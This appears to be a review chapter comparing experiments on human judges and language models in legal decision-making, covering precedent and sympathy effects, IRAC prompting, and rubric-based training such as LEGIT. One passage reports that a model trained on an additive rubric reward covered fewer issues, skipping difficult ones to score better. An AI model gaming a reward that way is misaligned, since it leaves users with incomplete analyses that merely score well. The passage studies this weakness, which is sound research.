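An answer to Ebrahimi Afrouzi would need evidence of what a system's decisions depend on. Better opinions would not be enough, because the monster's opinions are already as good as a human judge's. One test would be to change the legal reasons while keeping the wording nearly the same, and see whether the result changes. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could still reply that a sufficiently detailed set of correlations would pass this test.

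## Whether judges and models decide by the conventions they write in

Several teams have tested judges in experiments similar to the variant of the scooter case with the sick child. They randomly assign each judge one version of a case file, then compare the verdicts. If the groups are large enough, only the change in the file could explain a clear difference. Some researchers have since repeated these experiments with language models.

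### A war-crimes appeal with two changes

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A lower chamber had convicted the defendant of aiding and abetting war crimes. The tribunal's statute punishes aiding and abetting but does not define it, and the appeal depended on what the term means. Each judge had briefs from both sides, the agreed facts, the statute, the trial judgment and one earlier decision of the appeals chamber.

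The experimenters varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received a precedent in which the appeals chamber had rejected at length the defence's reading of the law, while others received one with a definition that would have cleared the defendant. The defendant was either a conciliatory Croat who expressed regret or a hateful Serbian nationalist. A judge may consider remorse when setting a sentence, but neither remorse nor nationality bears on whether the defendant committed the crime.

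The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but none mentioned the defendant's character.

This result fits Hutcheson's and Frank's views of judging. A grader who read only the written reasons would have credited the judges for addressing a precedent that apparently made no difference to their decisions, and would have seen no sign of the defendant's influence.

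But the precedent that favoured the defendant was weak. The chamber had not discussed its definition at length, and the outcome of the earlier case did not depend on it, so a lawyer could treat the definition as a passing remark. The judges' reasons were also short, averaging 94 words for the American judges, so their omissions reveal less. And with 31 judges, a 45-point gap is about seven judges deciding differently.

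### The same appeal in seven countries

Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, expanded the experiment to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States, a total that includes the original American results. Outside the United States, they added a third precedent, a disguised version of the real decision in which the tribunal had reversed the conviction on the same facts. They also asked each judge to set a prison sentence and explained the task with an example of 10, 25 or 40 years.

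Most judges upheld the conviction whichever precedent they read. The rate of upholding was only six percentage points lower among judges who read the identical-facts precedent than among those who read the one supporting the conviction, a difference that chance could explain. The rate differed by nine points between the two defendants, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .06). The arbitrary number in the sentencing example had the clearest effect. Judges who saw a higher number tended to impose longer sentences.

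The Americans made up about a tenth of the sample, so if their gap was 45 points, an overall gap of nine points means the gap among everyone else was about five. Either American judges are unusual or the first experiment overstated the effect of sympathy, as small experiments with striking results often do.

The finding on precedent is also less conclusive than it sounds, because the 95% confidence interval includes odds of upholding the conviction up to four times as high with the supportive precedent as with the opposing one. If 75% of judges upheld the conviction with the opposing precedent, odds four times as high would mean that 92% upheld it with the supportive one. The data do not rule out this difference of 17 percentage points, which would matter a great deal to a defendant.

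Citing the precedent was weak evidence that it had decided the case. Among judges who mentioned it in their reasons, the gap between the supportive and the identical-facts precedents was 11 points, which could still be due to chance. The judges had done the reading. The experimenters' computers logged which document each judge had open, and the Americans spent a larger share of their time on the precedent than judges from every other country but one.

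#### Chinese judges

The Chinese results suggest the opposite. China's Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite ordinary earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and in surveys most Chinese judges say that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their work. But *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) reports that 60% of the judges who received the identical-facts precedent reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those who received the other two precedents. The judges spent 13% of their time on the precedent and 4% on statutes. 68% opened the precedent first, but only 29% mentioned it in their reasons.

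In China, the citation convention seems to affect whether judges cite precedent more than whether they use it. A grader who relied on the written reasons would underestimate precedent's influence on Chinese judges and overestimate its influence on American judges. Looking at seven countries separately makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance, but this gap is too large to dismiss easily.

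#### Precedents that judges do follow

Spamann and colleagues do not conclude that precedent never matters. After the US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage, every American court followed the decision, including those that had previously ruled the other way. Everyone agreed on what the ruling required, and a lower court that defied it could expect to be reversed.

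The experiment lacked both conditions. The judges sat on the tribunal's highest chamber, so nobody could overrule them, and they were interpreting the law of an unfamiliar court. A trial judge in the scooter case, by contrast, would know that the appeal court had excused the wheelchair user and could overturn the courier's fine.

### Judges who resist political bias

The best evidence that legal training shapes decisions comes from *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016). Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues asked 253 American state judges to interpret two ambiguous statutes and varied a politically charged detail that had no bearing on the legal question.

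The first statute banned "depositing" junk or debris in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 refillable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. In one version they were aid workers helping people who crossed illegally, and in the other they were construction workers building a fence to keep them out. The second statute made it a crime for an official to "knowingly violate" a ban on disclosing confidential information. A police officer had tipped off a family-planning centre about an infiltrator. The centre provided information about abortion in one version and counselled women against it in the other. Judges had to decide whether the officer was guilty even though the officer did not know the ban existed.

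The 800 members of the public read the statutes in line with their cultural values. The judges' values also divided them over climate change and marijuana legalisation, but not over how to read the statutes. The same was true of the 217 lawyers. The 284 law students were only modestly less biased than the public.

Kahan and colleagues explain this with Llewellyn's idea of "situation sense", a trained ability to recognise the features of a case that matter in law. They compare it to the way experienced doctors recognise a disease before ordering tests. This fits the more favourable reading of Hutcheson, that long practice had trained the judge's hunches. The protection seems limited to legal questions, since the same judges were as divided as anyone over climate change.

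These results are compatible with the war-crimes experiment. Kahan and colleagues tested whether a detail pulled judges with different values in opposite directions, but remorse might appeal to judges of every outlook. A judge could therefore resist political bias and still be more lenient toward a remorseful defendant.

Kahan and colleagues also did not show that the statutes decided the outcome. They varied the parties but not the statutes, so their experiment showed that one improper influence was absent, but did not test whether the judges used *ejusdem generis* or any other canon. Holste and Spamann (2025) point out in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that even when experimenters have measured a bias, much of the variation between judges' decisions remains unexplained, and that either law or something else could account for it.

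### GPT-4o and GPT-5 as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the American version of the war-crimes appeal. The precedent strongly affected its decisions, but the defendant's character did not. They tried to make it behave more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, also by Posner and Saran, describes GPT-4o as acknowledging the sympathetic facts and then dismissing them as legally irrelevant.

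GPT-4o's decisions were closer than the judges' to what a conventional opinion would suggest. Its training data may have contributed to this result, because the tribunal's decisions and the results of the original experiment were public long before OpenAI trained it.

#### A car accident and a cap on damages

The second comparison concerns choice of law, the question of which state's law governs a dispute that touches several states. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car-accident case in which the choice of law could determine whether a cap on damages applied. Courts following an older rule use the law of the place where the accident happened, while those following a modern standard use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. They varied where the lawsuit was filed (Wyoming or South Dakota, whose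 courts take different approaches), where the accident happened (Kansas or Nebraska), and which party was more sympathetic.

Klerman and Spamann found only weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions. They had not expected so many judges to award full compensation when the law seemed to require a cap. This time, sympathy for a party had no detectable effect. Across these experiments, the finding that law has a weak influence has been more consistent than the finding that sympathy has a strong one.

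In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5, which reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard. The 61 judges had done so 52% of the time. They did somewhat better under the rule than under the standard, though the difference was not statistically clear.

A score of 52% could reflect random decisions or a consistent preference for full compensation. If about half the versions of the case called for a cap, a judge who always awarded full compensation would also be right about half the time. Klerman and Spamann found that judges leaned towards the injured party under both the rule and the standard. They also found that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to decide as the older rule would require. Marking a decision simply wrong is harsher under the standard than under the rule, because somebody first has to decide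 which state has the most significant relationship to the accident.

#### Why Posner does not call the models better judges

Posner and Saran argue that the judges' apparent weakness compared with the models is a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. They also compare GPT-4o with law students. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the war-crimes appeal to 91 students at elite American law schools, who followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. GPT-4o behaved almost exactly like them. Posner and Saran reason that GPT-4o must therefore be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals.

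GPT-4o's resemblance to students in one case is weak evidence of how good a judge it would be. In the experiment by Kahan and colleagues, legally irrelevant details swayed students more easily than they swayed judges, so students are not reliably rigid.

The war-crimes appeal is also a poor example of a wise departure from the rules. The two defendants differed in nationality as well as remorse, and the question was whether their conduct was a crime. A judge who frees the Croat and convicts the Serb for the same acts is not correcting a harsh rule. The car-accident case fits Posner's argument better, because full compensation for an injured person is a recognisable idea of justice, although the legislators who capped compensation had rejected it.

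Posner gave a different kind of reason in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He said that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and have no access to the motives and institutional pressures behind it. If the realists are right that opinions misdescribe how judges decide, a model that learned from those opinions might follow that formal reasoning more closely than the judges who wrote them.

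Posner also objected that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, but the war-crimes experiment suggests that the same is true of judges. He added that courts belong to a hierarchy that would be hard to reproduce with machines. In a case that could go either way, he would rather have a human flip the coin "so we can argue about it". That preference is about who should hold power, so results about accuracy can't answer it.

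### When the rule seems unjust

Suppose the courier had ridden into the park to reach somebody who had collapsed. The ordinance might still cover the scooter, but many judges would look for a way to excuse the rider. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) studies this kind of conflict between a rule and justice in a particular case. Its six experiments used short scenarios to compare laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and produced about 50,000 decisions.

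People balanced the legal rules against justice. The models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when instructed to decide by justice. They became somewhat less rigid when told to consider sympathy for a party or asked to predict what a judge would do, but they remained far more rigid than people.

A committed formalist judge would keep to the rule even when asked for justice instead. These models followed the rule but gave it up just as readily when asked, which makes it harder to call them formalists. A developer who writes the instructions therefore decides much of the outcome in advance, as Coan and Surden would expect.

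Requiring reasons also had little effect on the models' decisions, unlike people's. The human results fit Frank's view that people drop conclusions they cannot support.

Precedents also had little effect, which seems to contradict Posner and Saran's finding for the same model, GPT-4o. The difference may come from the cases. In their war-crimes appeal, the statute didn't define the key term, so the precedent was the main source of law on it. When a rule conflicts with justice, the model already has a rule to apply, so a precedent may not change its answer.

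The models' decisions varied much less than people's did. Consistency is usually a virtue in a court, but if the shared answer is bad, a thousand couriers would receive the same unjust fine. In *AI and the Law*, Katz proposes assessing such systems for sensitivity, bias and persuasiveness as well as accuracy and consistency. Katz also describes experiments on contracts in which people sometimes gave up their rights or shared a loss when the other side was in real difficulty. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as legally and morally right.

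### The outcomes and the facts of past cases

A lawyer reads a precedent's outcome together with its facts. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how each affects a model's decision. They showed models three past cases and had them decide refund, warranty and similar requests under written policies. They kept the request the same and changed either the past cases' recorded decisions or their facts.

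In one example, a customer asks the game shop Steam for a refund after an update removed the game's advertised online mode. The customer bought the game nine days ago and has played it for three hours. The policy guarantees refunds within 14 days and under two hours of play, and leaves other requests to the shop's discretion. When the three recorded past cases ended in denials, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six attempts. When the researchers changed those denials to approvals, it approved the request all six times and cited "similar past cases" in its reason.

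The main experiment used 65 requests that DeepSeek had approved in some trial runs and denied in others. For each request, a researcher wrote two sets of past cases by altering a few of its details. Roughly, one set was weaker than the request and the other was stronger. The table compares DeepSeek's approval rates with what a lawyer could argue under the "result model" of precedent, in which a decision binds only in cases at least as strong for the side that won.

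| Past cases | Recorded decision | What a lawyer could argue | Requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Approved | Approve, since even weaker requests succeeded | 73.6% |
| Weaker | Denied | Either result is open | 28.7% |
| Weaker | None shown | Either result is open | 59.2% |
| Stronger | Approved | Either result is open | 44.1% |
| Stronger | Denied | Deny, since even stronger requests failed | 5.6% |
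| Stronger | None shown | Either result is open | 33.1% |

Without any past cases, DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the requests. The comparison is rough because those prompts also left out the step of looking up past cases in a database.

Where the past cases give a lawyer a strong argument, DeepSeek's decisions moved in the expected direction. It did worse at distinguishing cases. A shop's refusal of a customer who had played for 120 hours is no reason to refuse one who had played for three. Yet when the past cases were denials of weaker requests, DeepSeek approved requests about half as often as it did without past cases.

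The model's response to cases with no recorded decision is the clearest departure from legal method. A lawyer can neither follow nor distinguish a case without knowing how it was decided, yet replacing weaker cases of this kind with stronger ones lowered approvals by 26 points. Perhaps the request looked worse next to stronger ones, or the model noticed what the request lacked. Either way, the shift was not a reliable correction. Human annotators judged 39 of the requests clearly approvable or clearly deniable under the policies, and approvals fell by about the same amount in both groups.

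DeepSeek gave less weight to the outcomes of less similar cases, as a lawyer would. When the past cases came from a different request under the same policy, changing the recorded decisions moved approvals by 9 points instead of 43. But the facts of those cases still moved approvals by 22 points.

Some of the recorded decisions were also plainly wrong. In the Steam example, the altered record included a refund on an account banned for cheating, which the policy excludes. DeepSeek treated the record as a reason to approve another customer's refund, but a careful lawyer would first ask whether the shop had made a mistake.

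GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same two effects, and recorded decisions also swayed Claude Haiku 5.5. On a separate set of invented policies, letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect of recorded decisions from 55 points to 38. These models used past outcomes somewhat as precedent, but without the step in which a lawyer asks whether the differences between the cases matter. Past decisions had no formal authority under the company policies in the experiment, so the models might handle binding court rulings differently.

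### What a changed verdict reveals

Grading could not have produced these findings, because a grader sees one opinion for one set of facts and cannot know what the writer would have decided if the defendant had been less likeable. An experimenter learns something about the decision process by changing the facts and comparing verdicts, even if nobody writes an opinion.

In the experiment with judges, each judge decides the appeal once, because a judge who saw it again with a different defendant would guess the experiment's purpose. Spamann and Klöhn can therefore estimate how much the defendant's character mattered on average, but cannot tell which of the 31 judges it influenced. A model can decide the same case hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts, so a researcher can measure how that model responds to a specific change. However, the result may no longer hold after the developer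 updates the model.

The cases were simplified. The judges read a file for less than an hour, with no hearing or colleagues to persuade. Spamann and colleagues reply that judges sitting alone decide many ordinary cases on paper in about that time. The scenarios and refund requests that researchers gave to models were even shorter.

Findings about one model may also not hold for another. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models advised people on whether to break a contract when they had a better offer and could fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Posner and Saran tested only one OpenAI model in each study, so their results are weak evidence about AI judges in general.

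A changed verdict also doesn't show the intermediate steps that led to it. Research on whether a model's stated reasoning is the reasoning it used has the same limit when it looks only at inputs and answers. GPT-4o's decisions in the war-crimes appeal depended on the precedent, but it may have worked out the holding and applied it, or just leaned towards the side that won the earlier case, as DeepSeek did with refunds.

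An experimenter could use the scooter case to test between these possibilities by keeping the wheelchair user's victory but changing the reason for it. The appeal court would rule only that nobody had proved the wheelchair was in the park, which would not help the courier. If adding this precedent still made a model more likely to excuse the courier, the model would be responding to the outcome and not the holding, however well its opinion discussed the case.

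## What changes when models are made to follow the conventions

The war-crimes and refund experiments changed the case but not the instructions. Other researchers keep the case fixed and instruct or train a model to argue as lawyers do. If telling a model to use IRAC changes which of its answers are right, the layout affects how the model decides, but if the answers stay the same, the layout affects only how they are presented.

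Whether the result comes before or after the analysis could matter more to a model than to a person. A judge who has already decided that the courier must pay can put that result at the top or bottom of the opinion without changing it. A model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it, so a model that puts the result first can't use its written analysis of "other vehicle" to reach it. This should matter less for models that reason privately before they answer.

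Almost any change to a prompt will change some answers, so a few changed answers are weak evidence that IRAC itself helps. Prompts that use IRAC also have to produce better results than prompts with other instructions.

### Asking for IRAC

COLIEE, an annual competition in legal text processing, includes true-or-false questions from the Japanese bar exam. Models read the relevant articles of law and decide whether a statement follows from them. In *Legal Prompting*, Yu, Quartey and Schilder (2022) got their best results from prompts that named a legal layout such as IRAC. With these prompts, the model answered 81.5% of the 2021 questions and 74.3% of the 2022 questions correctly, compared with 70.4% and 67.9% for the best competition entries.

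Those entries mostly used much smaller models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the layout. A follow-up by the same team, *Exploring the Effectiveness of Prompt Engineering for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2023), comes closer to isolating it. It tested nine layouts from legal teaching on GPT-3.5, along with other prompts. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of correct answers.

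| Prompt | 2021 (of 81) | 2022 (of 109) |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 59 | 82 |
| IRAC | 61 | 77 |
| Best of the nine layouts that year | 65 | 81 |
| Eight solved examples from past exams | 62 | 86 |

In 2021, a plain true-or-false request produced 58 correct answers and IRAC produced 61. With an older version of GPT-3, adding the word "following" to the plain request produced two more correct answers. Seven of the nine layouts produced 61 correct answers in 2021, including one that has no place for the issue. In 2022, "Let's think step by step" beat the best of the nine by one question.

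GPT-3.5 did not always follow the layout either. In one published example, it was told to use IRAC to assess the statement that a person who owes compensation for injuring somebody may not cancel that debt against money the injured party owes them. GPT-3.5 began with "False" and then explained why the person may not do so, which is what the statement says. It put its conclusion first instead of last, and its reasons contradicted that conclusion. Yu, Quartey and Schilder say it is unclear whether such prompts teach a model to "think like a lawyer".

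### Splitting a rule into its elements

*System L* (Li, Feng and Ng, 2026) observes that IRAC orders the stages of an analysis but leaves much of the work within each stage unspecified. *Chain of Logic* (Servantez, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) had already tried to specify the application stage. Its prompt shows the model one worked example under a different rule. The model then splits the new rule into elements, writes a formula for how they combine, answers a question about each element, and puts the answers into the formula.

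One of their rules says when a state's courts may hear a case against a defendant. The defendant must live in the state (A), or have sufficient contacts with it (B) and face a claim that arises from those contacts (C):

A or (B and C).

In the example, Dustin lives in Arizona and repairs computers in Oregon and two other states. He has a car crash in Oregon on the way to a job in Washington, and the other driver sues him in Oregon. Using Chain of Logic, GPT-3.5 found A false and B and C true, and concluded that the court could hear the case. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, it decided that the crash had nothing to do with his Oregon business and concluded that the court could not. Servantez and colleagues treat the first answer as correct. But the answers differ over C, whether the crash was connected to his Oregon business, and the formula doesn't determine that. Writing out the logic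 helps a lawyer see that this is the point to argue.

The researchers tested three rules from LegalBench on four models. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the three rules.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 76.3 | 90.4 | 74.2 | 60.8 |
| "Issue, rule, application, conclusion" | 57.2 | 90.6 | 65.3 | 62.8 |
| Step-by-step example | 70.1 | 89.1 | 71.8 | 46.4 |
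| Chain of Logic | 87.0 | 92.3 | 74.6 | 63.1 |

Merely naming the four parts of IRAC lowered GPT-3.5's score by 19.1 points. Most of the drop came from 54 questions about a type of loan clause, where its accuracy fell from 87.0% to 42.6%.

Chain of Logic helped GPT-3.5 a great deal, but the other three models each scored less than two points higher with it than with their best alternative. GPT-4 had little room to improve. GPT-3.5 gained most on questions where it had to add up sums of money from several claims, scoring 36 points higher on one set of these than when asked the plain question. So at least part of the benefit came from keeping careful track of figures, which is also useful outside law.

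The researchers also removed one step at a time on the Dustin type of question. GPT-3.5 lost 25.9 points without the labels "rule", "facts" and "issue" on the input, compared with 14.8 without the logical formula. This suggests that simple labels can affect a model's decisions. However, the task had only 50 questions, so each change should be a multiple of two points, and none of the reported changes is.

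Splitting up rules may still help newer models. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that frontier models fail on rules with several interacting conditions even when they have the full text of the legislation.

### Comparing a model's steps with an expert's

ChatGPT gave reasonable answers to 50 legal scenarios, but its reasoning mostly did not match that of legal experts, according to *Can ChatGPT Perform Reasoning Using the IRAC Method in Analyzing Legal Scenarios* (2023).

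Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison on a larger scale in *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models*. They collected 1,389 Chinese documents on insider trading (trading shares on confidential information). Legal experts designed a template based on IRAC, and students and a language model filled it in for each document, with human review. A typical completed template has about 43 entries, such as dates, amounts and descriptions of what the trader knew.

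A model reads the facts and writes an analysis of the trader's liability. IRAC Recall is the average share of the experts' entries that the analysis matches:

IRAC Recall = (1/N) × Σ (Oᵢ ÷ Rᵢ),

where N is the number of cases, Rᵢ is the number of entries the experts listed for case i, and Oᵢ is the number the model matched. If the experts listed ten entries for the scooter case and a model matched six, it would score 60%. Dates and amounts must match exactly, while a program judges whether descriptions are similar enough in meaning. The measure ignores the order of the steps, and a model loses nothing for adding false ones.

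A second score measures coherence. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-R1, gives each analysis an A (1 point) for complete and rigorous reasoning, a B (0.5) for reasoning with gaps, or a C (0) for disorganised or legally wrong reasoning. The score is the average of these points.

Each model first answered a basic prompt, then followed a sequence of steps that experts designed: how the inside information arose, whether the trader knew it, the trades, the illegal gains, the applicable law and the penalty. This sequence is closer to a checklist for one offence than to plain IRAC. The table shows results for eight of the 19 models.

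| Model | Recall, basic | Recall, expert sequence | Coherence, basic | Coherence, expert sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer-LLM | 45.9 | 52.6 | 27.7 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 71.8 | 68.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | 64.0 | 66.5 | 61.1 | 71.0 |
| o3-mini | 63.6 | 67.4 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| o1-mini | 72.5 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 80.0 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.8 | 58.6 | 94.8 | 62.7 |
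| QwQ-32B | 65.7 | 55.5 | 93.7 | 59.9 |

The expert sequence raised recall for 13 of the 19 models and lowered it for six. All four models specialised in law improved on both scores, while most of the reasoning models became less coherent. The losses in recall are notable because the expert sequence names several of the things that recall counts, so a model could have gained points just by including them.

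Legal experts who read the weaker analyses found misapplied provisions and invented content. Yu, Lin and colleagues suggest that the expert sequence forced reasoning models away from how they normally work. That is plausible, but the experts saw only the written analyses, so their findings can't confirm it.

In a third condition, each model planned its own sequence before starting, and these plans worked better than the experts' sequence. The plans varied in form, but in the three models the researchers examined, they consistently covered the same seven core legal elements. The models apparently did better when they chose the order themselves but still addressed what the law required.

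### Training a model to use IRAC

A developer can also train a model to follow the layout. *Unlocking LLM Legal Reasoning with IRAC-Constrained Chain-of-Thought* (2026) presents a two-stage method called IRAC-R1. First, a small open model learns to imitate IRAC analyses written by a stronger model. Then it is trained further by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score for each answer. Part of the score is for following the IRAC structure.

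On a set of bar exam questions, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 47.9% to 58.1%. Some or all of this gain may have come from learning from a stronger teacher model rather than from IRAC. Isolating the effect of IRAC requires a comparison with a model trained on the same teacher's explanations without the IRAC structure. The paper attributes the gain to IRAC rather than to step-by-step reasoning in general, which makes it the most direct support for the IRAC structure among these studies.

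The paper also concludes that finding the law seems to be a bigger obstacle than reasoning about it. Yet even when given the relevant passage, the trained model answered only 61.5% of the questions correctly.

Other developers reward the legal syllogism, an older pattern in which a general rule and a specific fact lead to a conclusion. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) uses a second model to check for this pattern as part of the reward. *An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise trains a model first on examples and then by reinforcement learning.

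Rewards for structure have a weakness, because it is easier to recognise a rule and a conclusion than to tell whether one supports the other. In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law*, Brena, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) had two law students independently mark up ten tax opinions. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, their agreement was 0.72 on which passages were conclusions and 0.61 on which were rules. Their agreement on which passage directly supported which was only 0.02 to 0.12 under strict matching and 0.36 under looser matching. Agreement was higher, about 0.59, on whether one passage supported another through any number of steps. If trained readers disagree this much about the links, a reward based on them will be noisy, and a model may learn to produce the labelled parts without the reasoning between them.

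### Turning judgments into rubrics

In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) reward legal content instead of labels. Their dataset, LEGIT, contains about 24,000 Korean civil and administrative judgments. A language model turned each judgment into a tree. The top of the tree contains what the claimant wants and the court's final order. The levels below contain the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each, with smaller issues under larger ones.

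In one case, a family sued an insurer after a death. The insurer had to pay if the death was an accident, which the contract defined as sudden, fortuitous and external. The last condition depended on whether the person had choked or died of an existing illness. An analysis that correctly predicts the court's order but doesn't address the cause of death is less useful to a lawyer than one that addresses it.

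LEGIT gives up to 10 points:

score = 5F + 2(C ÷ N) + 3(K ÷ N).

F is 1 if the model predicts the court's order and 0 if it doesn't. N is the number of issues below the top of the tree, C is how many of them the model discusses, and K is how many of those it decides as the court did. Lee and colleagues left out cases where the judge had discretion over the result, such as the amount of damages.

#### Better answers that cover fewer issues

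Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning with this score as the reward. The model's average score rose from 4.02 to 4.77, close to the 4.82 of a related model almost seven times its size. The trained model also predicted more orders correctly and decided more issues the way the court had, but it discussed fewer issues.

In the scooter case, suppose the tree has two issues, the meaning of "vehicle" and the effect of the wheelchair ruling, and the court finds against the courier on both. A model that discusses only the first issue, and gets that issue and the order right, scores 7.5. A model that discusses both but misjudges the ruling's effect, and therefore predicts the wrong order, scores 3.5. Mentioning an issue never loses points directly, but leaving out a difficult one can be safer if discussing it might lead the model to the wrong order.

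Lee and colleagues give a similar explanation. In their data, models were more likely to get a larger issue wrong after misjudging a smaller one beneath it than after skipping the smaller issues altogether.

Lawyers would not accept this trade, because the courier's lawyer will raise the wheelchair ruling whether or not the city's lawyer mentions it, and the judge will want to know why it doesn't decide the case. The convention requires an opinion both to address the ruling and to get it right, but a reward that adds up points lets a model do worse on one if it does better on the other. A developer could instead award the points for the order only if the model covered the main issues, although the model might then mention them only briefly.

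#### Does the rubric improve the decision?

The researchers also trained the same model with a reward for the final order alone. This version scored only 4.31 overall and predicted the order correctly less often than the model trained on the full rubric. Rewarding the steps apparently improved the decision too, as Lightman and colleagues had found in mathematics.

This is better evidence than a gain in style, but it is weak evidence about layout because LEGIT does not require headings or a fixed order. The improvement came from practice on the issues that courts had considered relevant, which is part of the method of justification. The researchers ran each kind of training only once, so chance could explain some of the difference.

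#### Giving the model legal sources

Adding possibly relevant statutes and precedents to the prompt (retrieval) raised the untrained model's score by about 0.4. Unlike reinforcement learning, retrieval improved all three parts of the score. A statute often lists the conditions that a court must consider, so it can help a model identify issues as well as decide them.

But models improved even when they were given few of the right sources. One search method found only about 4% of the sources that the courts had cited, yet across three models it produced between a third and two thirds of the gain that came from supplying all of them. Lee and colleagues suspect that reading any related law leads a model to reason in a more legal way. If so, some of the benefit of retrieval resembles that of an IRAC prompt.

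### Other explanations for the gains

Asking a model to work through several stages usually produces a longer answer, which gives the model more computation before it concludes. Length can't fully explain the results, because GPT-3.5 scored lower with step-by-step examples, which also lengthen answers, than it did on the plain question. Still, longer drafts scored slightly higher on LegalReasonBench, and a longer analysis has more chances to match an entry in IRAC Recall. A researcher could test for the effect of length by comparing IRAC with a non-legal four-part layout, such as "background, options, discussion, advice", under the same word limit.

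Training with LEGIT's full rubric also took longer, at 41.6 hours compared with 18.6 hours for the final order alone. Much of the extra time may have gone into grading, but a fair test would give both methods the same budget.

LLM judges are another concern because they can respond to style. DeepSeek-R1, which scored coherence on the insider-trading cases, was itself one of the models tested, and it gave itself the highest score under the basic prompt. Its grades agreed with those of legal experts on 88% of a sample of 380 analyses. Favouritism can't explain why it scored its own work 32 points lower under the expert sequence.

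LEGIT used one judge for training and another for testing, so the model could not succeed merely by exploiting the first judge's quirks. But the two judges could share a bias. The test judge was more lenient than human lawyers and sometimes accepted a legal concept that only resembled the right one.

The gains also may not carry over to the strongest current models. IRAC-R1 and LEGIT trained models with seven billion and four billion parameters, tiny by late-2026 standards. Small models may gain from a layout because they would otherwise skip steps that larger models take unprompted. The small gain for GPT-4 from Chain of Logic fits this explanation, as do the losses among reasoning models on the insider-trading cases, although o3-mini improved slightly.

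Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegien (2026), in *Investigating Expert-Based Prompt Engineering for Legal Entailment Tasks*, tested IRAC alongside four other aids, including dictionary definitions and a worked example. On average, smaller models did better as the researchers added more aids, while the most advanced reasoning model improved with a selection of them. Some subset of the aids usually worked best for a given model and task, so a developer can't assume that a layout that helps one model will help another.
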